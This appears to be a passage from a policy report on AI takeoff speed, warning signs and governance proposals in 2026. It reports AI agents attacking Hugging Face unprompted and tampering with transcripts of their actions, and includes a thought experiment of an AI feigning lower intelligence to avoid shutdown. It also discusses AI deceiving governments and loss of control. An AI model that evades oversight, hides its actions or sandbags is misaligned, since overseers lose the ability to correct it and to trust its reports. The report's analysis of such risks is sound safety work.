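The reason for the FTC's investigation is less clear. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) connects it with the wave of breaches, but Axios reported in September that the investigation had started before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. The breaches probably gave investigators more to ask about, even if something else prompted the investigation.

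The EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began three weeks after the attack, but legislators had fixed that date in 2024. California's incident-reporting law was already in force.

The measures that companies could not ignore came from existing laws, as did the Italian regulator's 2023 block on ChatGPT. Each measure that officials devised after July was voluntary, had no stated penalty or was still awaiting a vote.

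It is too early to say that the incidents failed to change the law. If Congress took 17 months to pass a law, as it did after the Exxon Valdez spill, it would do so in December 2027. But a capability that doubled every four months would grow about nineteenfold in that time.

### Why Congress had not acted

Visible harm was one of the conditions that led to a law after the Exxon Valdez spill, and it was the weakest of them in 2026. The government processed none of the visa applications, most people had never heard of Hugging Face, and no photograph of the attack could show harm the way the pictures of oily birds had.

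An AI researcher's resignation may have moved senators more than the breach did. LaCasse (2026) recounts in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that unnamed sources told Semafor a bipartisan Senate bill owed a lot to an Anthropic researcher who quit over fears of losing control of AI. That fits with how people judge unclear dangers, since anyone can understand somebody quitting out of fear, while a breach needs an expert to explain it.

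The FRONTIER Act was one of many proposals. It deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, and grew out of a draft from June. Its two sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, then disagreed over whether federal law should override stricter state laws, the same argument that had held up the oil spill bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes how the Democrat, Lori Trahan, came to favour letting states keep tougher rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Republican sponsor had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

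In the elections of 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so the result can't show how many voters were thinking of rogue agents. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about local construction.

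The new Democratic majorities, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, are too small to act alone. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) points out that most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump, who has opposed binding safety rules, can veto them. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a veto if every member voted.

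The US government still acted quickly on a different AI issue. On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of a large Nvidia customer to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, and the customer already faced allegations of helping to send restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues recount that within 25 days the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit Chinese developers' use of restricted chips abroad and blacklisted the customer. The department may have been preparing the rule already. It also had the legal power to act, members of both parties had bills ready, and everybody could blame a foreign rival, whereas the July attack came from an American company's own software.

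### How a warning can fail

People may blame an accident on somebody's mistake and stop looking for other causes. In August 1986, Soviet officials told an international meeting in Vienna that operator errors had caused the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. Six years later, an expert group at the International Atomic Energy Agency put much more weight on the reactor's design. Lowering the control rods, which should have shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Engineers had noticed this at another plant in 1983. Blaming the operators had made it easier to overlook a danger in every reactor of that type.

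OpenAI attributed its September incident to a configuration error, and there is no reason to doubt this. But the error only left a way out open, and the model took it. Correcting the setting does not stop the model from looking for another. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. With so many cases, explaining each one separately becomes less convincing.

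The AI Kill Switch Act followed the Hugging Face attack but might not have applied to it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of very large AI systems after a serious incident, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. However, Broadband Breakfast points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Birkland warned in a later book that governments can pass laws after a disaster without learning much from it.

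Repeated near misses can also come to seem normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on several earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers grew more willing to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

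A run of harmless incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 100 AI incidents each carried a 3% chance of disaster, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through all of them safely (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 100 harmless incidents can't rule out a risk nearly that high. They are even weaker evidence about the next model, which will probably be more capable. Outsiders may also have trouble checking whether a company has fixed a problem. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

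Finally, a warning can persuade people to speed up. Liu reports that senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. The day before, the vice president had said that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The official purpose of the Super Intelligence Force is to keep America ahead in the field.

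The argument against stopping alone is serious, because a country that did so might leave the lead to a less careful one. But the same argument makes the most alarming incidents the least likely to slow anyone down. If hundreds of agents can break into a company without being told to, a general may conclude that they would be even more useful under orders. People who see the attack as a new weapon in this way will want to have it first. Rival governments are more likely to be asked to slow down together by people who see it as a loss of control.

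## Whether a hard takeoff would be recognised in time

People could respond to the Hugging Face attack only after somebody had noticed it, and the same goes for a takeoff. After an AI system gains a capability, its developer has to measure it, people outside the company have to hear about it, and decision-makers have to believe it and act while action can still work. The takeoff continues during these steps, so a lot depends on how long they take compared with the takeoff itself.

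### Who would see it first

A developer can have a system for some time without knowing what it can do, because test results depend heavily on the software around the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores from the same day: 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

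A model might also mislead its developer. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. If it expects people to switch it off once they realise how close it is, its best strategy is to pretend to be less intelligent for a year.

That is a thought experiment, but the agents in the July attack did try to tamper with the transcripts of their actions, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper's 22 authors include senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

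Outsiders usually know less than the developer. Chan and colleagues point out that AI companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without anyone else seeing it. Existing reporting laws either do not cover this use adequately or do not specify which figures companies must report.

Fermi's nuclear chain reaction is an example of this gap. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky points out that Fermi knew three months beforehand that it was coming, because he had all the project's results. A physicist without them could still reasonably have thought it was fifty years away.

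In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. The harm an AI system causes can therefore reveal a capability to outsiders before the developer understands it. But if a company used a powerful system only to improve its own models, outsiders might get no such clue.

Secrecy also hides more when progress is faster. A company that keeps its best model to itself for four months ends up with twice the capability the public has seen if capability doubles every four months, but sixteen times as much if it doubles every month.

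Officials who do hear about a new capability must decide whether it is real. Their main source would be a company with reasons to exaggerate what its product can do and play down the danger. Even if they believe the company, they may be too late. Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" for the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That day might pass unnoticed, for example if a dangerous AI convinced the government that safety measures were working.

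### Four views of how much warning there would be

Yudkowsky expects the least warning, since he thinks people will be able to dispute every sign short of AGI itself. The *October 2017 Newsletter* of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, quoted his conclusion that unless people act despite the uncertainty, they will at best act too late to help much.

His view depends on the idea that a small technical improvement can cause an enormous change in what AI can do. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction. If 100,000 neutrons each produce an average of 0.99 successors, about four are left after a thousand generations. If they produce 1.01, there are about two billion. The physics is the same in both cases, and the uranium differs only slightly. In his debate with Christiano,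 Yudkowsky remarked that there had indeed been a nuclear pile that almost worked an hour before Fermi's did.

His other main example is human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only humans have built spacecraft. Someone who had watched brains grow gradually for millions of years would have had little reason to expect this. The supplement adds that nobody knows where similar thresholds lie for AI, so nobody can tell how near they are.

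Christiano expects plenty of warning. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and even the mediocre one will be worth a lot of money. By the time AI is extremely powerful, weaker systems should have visibly changed the world. He replies to the chimpanzee example that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology, so easy improvements remained. AI companies are trying to make useful products and should find such improvements quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a firm that makes brilliant products but forgets to hire salespeople. Its sales would leap when it hired some, but few real firms miss such an obvious gain.

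This reply seems right about evolution, and it weakens the analogy considerably. But it doesn't rule out thresholds, since a company can look hard for an improvement and still find it suddenly. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

His argument also works only if people *use* the weaker systems before the stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky doubts they will, because regulators can keep a useful product off the market for years. He has said that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car.

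*A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows how narrowly the world might pass Christiano's test, which requires output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Suppose people produce a constant 100 units a year and AI output triples annually. When AI output goes from 100 units to 300, total output doubles in one year, from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, the total rose from 101 to 200, which a little ordinary growth would turn into a full doubling. So the world gets Christiano's warning only if AI output grows more slowly than about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, with Anthropic's growing faster. Revenue is a poor measure of what AI produces, but its growth is close enough to the threshold that nobody should count on this warning.

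Kokotajlo thinks economic output is the wrong thing to watch. Gaining political power might take a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run, whereas speeding up the whole economy requires factories, new products and AI cheap enough to do millions of jobs. He compares this with European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up much until around 1850, so anyone relying on growth figures would have noticed Europe's rise to power about 150 years too late.

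His argument assumes that an AI can gain power with fewer or easier skills than it needs to transform an economy. He doesn't claim to know this, and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth speeds up. But the possibility that it comes before then makes economic statistics an unreliable warning.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the least worried about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will affect the world only as fast as people and organisations can adopt it, which may take decades in risky fields such as medicine. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. On this view, society would have years to respond even to a sudden breakthrough.

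That is reassuring only if AI has to spread through society before it can do serious damage. An AI that acted without a customer's permission, or that a company used to build better AI, could do such damage before hospitals and factories adopted it.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

Two well-known measures of AI gave very different impressions in 2026. On one of them, ARC-AGI-3, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software in early September, less than six months after the release.

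The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI calculates by combining many tests, stayed close to its trend. Its highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It rose about 16 points a year over that period, compared with a trend of 14 since September 2024.

Both results can be correct. If the puzzles in a test are about equally hard, a model that is slightly too weak will fail nearly all of them, and a somewhat better one will pass most. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which an AI's IQ triples every year. A rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, but a rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, changes society completely.

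The ARC scores therefore support Yudkowsky's claim that steady progress can produce sudden results, but they don't show that AI progress as a whole sped up. The index is better evidence of the overall pace. It suggests that no takeoff had begun among the models Epoch could test, though it doesn't cover models that companies had not yet released.

METR's time horizon should be a good way to spot acceleration, but it can no longer reliably measure the best models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. If the doubling time had since fallen from four months to one, METR's measurements could not reliably show it. METR can write longer tasks, but it takes time to find skilled people and time them on a two-week task.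 In a hard takeoff, AI might outgrow the new tasks before METR had finished testing them.

Measurements of AI research inside the companies are more direct. Favaro and Wright of Anthropic found in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning people supervised that work only at a high level. Chan and colleagues put the March figure at 1%. Yet Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

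A simple calculation makes the two findings less surprising. Suppose AI does a share *s* of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest as slowly as before. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s)

With 26% of the work automated, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup reaches 2 times at 50%, 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%. Real research is messier, since people and AI work at the same time and experiments need computing power. But the calculation suggests why a company could automate much of its research without much visible effect, then speed up sharply as it automated the last few tasks.

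Anthropic chose to publish the 26% figure and used its own models to rate the work. Some other companies also report such measures, but Chan and colleagues describe the reporting as incomplete and uneven. Outsiders would learn little from this reporting if companies stopped publishing just as the figures became alarming.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the wider economy well but AI companies badly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. At Anthropic, however, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. AI spread fastest where an intelligence explosion would begin, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence that people would have time to respond to one.

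### How close AI is to speeding itself up

Two papers of September 2026 tried to work out whether AI could drive its own acceleration. The 15% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues estimated comes from a model in which the acceleration sustains itself if

a × b × c > 1

Here *a* is the return to research, *b* is how much each extra point on Epoch's index adds to research effort, and *c* is the number of points that better algorithms add. They put *a* at roughly 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year. They put *c* at about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency. So *b* has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

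Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. In this model, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Their 9% figure for recent progress comes from a staff survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI had no clearly proven benefit for engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives about 9% a point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure lower.

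But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. There is no evidence that the gain came so late, but OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Chan and colleagues looked further ahead, to a time when AI does all the research. They also conclude that AI has not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. In their model the outcome depends on a number, *r*, which measures whether a growing supply of AI researchers outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If *r* is below 1, progress gradually fades. If it is above 1, progress accelerates. The number of successors per neutron plays a similar role in a nuclear pile,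 but researchers cannot measure *r* as physicists could measure that number.

Estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of the areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, so the data can't rule out that progress would fade. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to ideas may have come from the added computing power.

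With these estimates, the first doubling of software quality after full automation would take 4.5 months, the same as a doubling takes now, and each later one would take about 76% as long as the one before. About 17 months after full automation, AI progress would be ten times faster, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

In this model, progress would reach twice its present pace after about nine and a half months. If a company raised the alarm only then, about seven and a half months would remain before the pace reached ten times today's. Software quality would double four times in roughly the first year and five more times in the next five months. If the model continued to hold, quality would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen, because some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can only run so fast.

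Several things might slow progress much earlier. Testing new ideas takes computing power, and nobody knows how much AI researchers would need. Data may run short in fields such as biology, where experiments are slow. Some research tasks may be hard to automate. Training a leading model can take three months or more, although companies can improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch.

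Limits like these could also cause false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the process quickly and then gets stuck on another. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI improves one of them until it needs almost none. Training becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving. For a few months this might look like the start of an intelligence explosion, and officials who had reacted to one spurt might be slower to react to the next.

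They also think that AI could accelerate in a narrow set of skills first. It might become extraordinarily good at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, without improving much at messier work. The acceleration would then barely register in economic output, as Kokotajlo fears. But Chan and colleagues note that this unevenness could give society more time, since AI would be superhuman in a few fields long before it was superhuman in general.

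Forecasters disagree widely about how likely AI progress is to speed up sharply. In a METR study from August 2025, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) gave an 8% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029, while experts gave 20%. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different event, and his company would benefit if people believed him. Still, even an 8% chance is far too high for governments to ignore.

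### Three takeoffs against the clock

Nobody has timed a response to a takeoff, but other events give some idea of how long each step could take. The quick estimates below come from cases in which people moved fast, and the slow ones from cases in which they didn't.

| Step | Quick estimate | Slow estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Developer realises what its system is doing | 9 days (OpenAI after the July attack began) | 4 months (Anthropic and the visa applications) |
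| Outsiders hear about it | 1 day (OpenAI's announcement) | 2 weeks (Anthropic telling the State Department) |
| Decision-makers agree to act | 46 days (from the WHO's COVID-19 alarm to White House advice to avoid groups) | 20 months (from ChatGPT's release to the EU AI Act) |
| Action takes effect | 1 day (an order under existing law, as in Italy) | 24 months (from the EU Act to enforcement powers over general-purpose models) |
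| Total | 57 days | 48.5 months |

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The clock starts when AI reaches roughly human level.
- Each step begins only when the one before it has finished.
- Action can still work until the last day of the takeoff.
- Whatever officials decide to do is the right thing and succeeds.

The last two are generous.

| Length of takeoff | With the quick estimates | With the slow estimates |
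|---|---|---|
| One week | Too late. The developer's own recognition fails first, by two days | Too late. The developer's own recognition fails first |
| Six months | In time, with about four months left | Too late. Agreement fails first, by about 18 months |
| Five years | In time, with almost the whole takeoff left | In time, with less than a year left |

Better monitoring would not be enough in the one-week takeoff. Even if the developer understood its system at once and told everyone the same day, decision-makers who needed 46 days to agree would still be more than five weeks late.

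A takeoff this short is also the least plausible of the three with present methods, because a single long training run would take longer than that. The AI would have to improve itself in some quicker way. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computers OpenAI already has could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's models. A large workforce of AI researchers could therefore exist almost as soon as the first expert-level model did, so a very short takeoff is hard to rule out completely.

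The six-month takeoff depends most on how people respond. Governments could stop it if they reacted as fast as they did to COVID-19 and already had the legal power to act. If they had to pass a new law first, they could not stop it in time. They may also react more slowly to AI than to COVID-19, because by mid-March 2020 people were dying in large numbers and doctors agreed on the cause. However, many officials in 2026 already took the danger from AI seriously, which might shorten the time needed to reach agreement. They would still have to agree that this particular system was dangerous enough to stop.

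The slow steps take up four of the five years, about as long as the takeoff Tom Davidson once forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, and to become clearly superhuman within a year after that.

The results get worse if the point of no return comes halfway through the takeoff, as Kokotajlo's argument suggests it could. With the quick estimates, governments would still stop a six-month takeoff, but with only about a month left. With the slow estimates, they would now fail to stop the five-year takeoff too. They would agree on a law after two years, before the halfway point, but it would not take effect until long after.

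Reaching agreement takes 46 of the 57 days in the quick estimate. In the slow one, reaching agreement and putting the law into effect take 44 of the 48.5 months. Better tests and more openness from companies could save at most ten days in the quick estimate and 4.5 months in the slow one. Governments would save far more time by deciding beforehand what evidence would make them act and who could give the order.

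## What gives a society more time to adapt

Governments can save time by deciding beforehand when to act. AI companies can give society more time by introducing their systems in smaller steps or developing them more slowly. People can also prepare defences before a dangerous capability becomes widely available.

### Releasing AI gradually

In February 2023 OpenAI argued for releasing AI systems as it built them, each somewhat more capable than the last. It said this would let people find out for themselves what the systems did well and badly, give governments time to write rules, and let the company correct mistakes while they were still small.

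Few politicians took any interest in GPT-3 while only developers could use it, but regulators in Italy and China acted within five months of ChatGPT's release. The model behind ChatGPT was only moderately better than what developers already had, but anybody could try it.

Gradual release can also make AI arrive sooner, because each release earns money for training the next model and shows competitors what is possible. Google had kept its own chatbot from the public, but within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release it announced a rival. People also get used to small steps, so if every model is only slightly more worrying than the last, there may never be an obvious moment to object.

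A company that withholds a model prevents customers from misusing it, but makes the next public jump larger. If capability doubles every four months, a company that releases each improvement gives the public three doublings in a year, while one that waits until the end of the year gives them a single eightfold jump. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Everyone else would then have less warning, unless the companies described what they were withholding.

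### Preparing before a capability spreads

A company can also announce a dangerous capability and at first give it only to people who can use it for defence. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, proposed in 2025 that society should plan around "adaptation buffers", the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when many people can get it. She argued that permanently preventing a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. The buffer gives people a limited time to make the capability less dangerous.

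In 2024 Jamie Bernardi and colleagues described how people could use that time to make a harmful use of AI less likely, stop it from causing damage, or limit the damage afterwards. For example, when criminals use AI to imitate a manager's voice and get money from a bank, the police can pursue people who sell voice-imitation services, the bank can ring the manager back on a known number, and an insurer can refund the victim. None of these measures requires control over the AI model.

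Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download and run an open model, so a company can't withdraw it after release. If, on 1 March, a closed model became able to find serious software flaws, defenders could expect an open model to match it around 1 July.

Four months is enough to write a software patch, but not always enough to get everyone to install it. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017 for the flaw that WannaCry exploited 59 days later, yet the attack still disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. Biological defences take longer. The COVID-19 vaccine was developed in record time and still took eleven months. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up both attack and defence in computing, but that a biological virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture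 a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

Buffers also become less useful when capabilities arrive faster. Suppose each new capability requires two months of defensive work, the same team does all of it, and open models match each capability four months after it first appears. If a new capability appears every four months, the team finishes each time with two months to spare. If one appears every month, the team finishes the third just in time and the fourth a month late. By the tenth, it is seven months late, even though every capability still has a four-month buffer.

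The four-month lag is an average for general ability, so the lag for a particular dangerous ability could be shorter. Anyone who stole a closed model would also end the buffer at once. Nor does the buffer protect against an AI that acts on its own before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Scientists have sometimes stopped dangerous work before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which could cause tumours in hamsters, into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried about what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

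In July 1974, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists around the world to pause two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched its likely danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued detailed guidelines.

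The scientists took almost two years to get from the letter to the guidelines, which was not especially quick, but the moratorium protected people in the meantime. They could stop before they agreed on how dangerous the work was, because they only had to put off a short list of experiments until they had discussed them.

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA research had several advantages that AI companies lack. Few laboratories could do the work. Most American researchers in the field depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. Nobody was selling a product yet, and Genentech, the first major company in the field, was not founded until April 1976. Researchers lost some publications because of the delay of several months, but it did not threaten to put them out of business.

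The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, and the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme during the same years. Biologists later concluded that they had overestimated the danger, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines within three years. The case is good evidence that scientists can agree to stop, but it can't show that stopping prevented a disaster.

### Promises to pause and automatic triggers

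Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy similarly committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The company removed that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

That exception covers most situations in which a pause would matter. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The original pledge was easiest to make while the danger was distant and stopping would have done the company little harm. When the pledge became harder to keep, the company could change it without anyone else's permission.

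Stock exchanges have a trigger that works even among competitors. American exchanges introduced automatic trading halts after the crash of 1987. Now, if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, they all stop trading for 15 minutes, unless the trading day is nearly over. These halts occurred four times in March 2020. Nobody had to persuade the exchanges that the situation was serious, because they had already agreed on the threshold. The halts were also short and applied to every exchange.

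On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared thresholds for AI in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building more powerful systems. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and OpenAI suggested perplexity as one of the tests for deciding when a model had reached it.

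Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity usually falls smoothly as developers train a model, and they can measure it before anyone knows what the finished model can do. That makes it a more convenient trigger than a test on which scores suddenly leap. But companies' figures would be comparable only if they used the same texts and divided them into pieces in the same way. Companies can also make a model far better at long tasks by training it on those tasks, without improving its predictions of ordinary text, and a limit on perplexity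 alone would miss that improvement.

OpenAI's proposal included no penalty that would stop a company from abandoning it. OpenAI pointed out that pausing in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and gave this as a reason for common standards.

### Outside evaluators

Companies that agree to slow down need a way to check that the others are doing so. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes a three-step plan that starts with such checks. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps do not have to happen strictly in that order.

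Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about the need to slow down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take control of computers across the internet.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit depends on using the time for that research, since a company that spends the delay preparing a larger training run gains very little safety.

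Anthropic carried out the first step fairly quickly. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needed approval to publish.

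OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Evaluators are supposed to be financially independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says they must not own shares in the company they evaluate or receive funding from it. But the companies still choose their evaluators.

METR did produce useful information. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. METR's researchers believed that this was largely because of help from AI. An outsider could hardly have made that estimate without access to internal data and staff.

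In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, objects that six people can check only a small part of what a company that size does. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The AI evaluators also have no power to stop anything. METR can only publish what it finds, whereas bank examiners belong to an agency that can punish the bank.

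In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that mandatory risk reports would do much more. A company could satisfy the wording of the rule with a report that revealed little, and somebody would still have to decide what happened when a report was inadequate.

### Waiting before AI builds its successor

On 30 November, Amodei proposed some of the missing powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wanted companies to assess the risks when they start training a leading model or using it internally, not only when they sell it. Under his proposal, authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk or lacked safeguards that matched its abilities.

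The most novel proposal was a speed limit. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, which would give people time to study the new model. Regulators could extend the wait.

Chan and colleagues' projection, in which software quality doubles faster and faster after full automation, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose every doubling requires a new model, and nothing improves during the wait that follows it. Nine doublings would then take this long:

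| Wait after each doubling | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| 14 days | 21 months |
| 60 days | 33 months |
| 90 days | 41 months |

These figures overstate the benefit, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. But the rule would slow the last doublings most. The ninth would take about two weeks without a wait, so a 90-day wait would give people much more time to study the eighth model before anyone could use it to build the ninth.

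Companies could get round the rule by improving an existing model in many small steps and saying that no single step produced a much more capable model. To prevent this, regulators would need to measure the total improvement since the last waiting period.

Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself. It also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, and began moving more than a hundred others. It had also paused general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Smaller research projects continued, so the company may recover some of the lost time once training begins.

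A six-week delay is short. If capability doubles every four months, a rival that keeps going gains about 27% in that time. Anthropic's share price rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently weren't very worried, although other things in the essay may have pleased them.

### The problem of rivals

Amodei called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. ABC News reports his estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every wait delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese companies did not wait, two to six waits would use up that lead.

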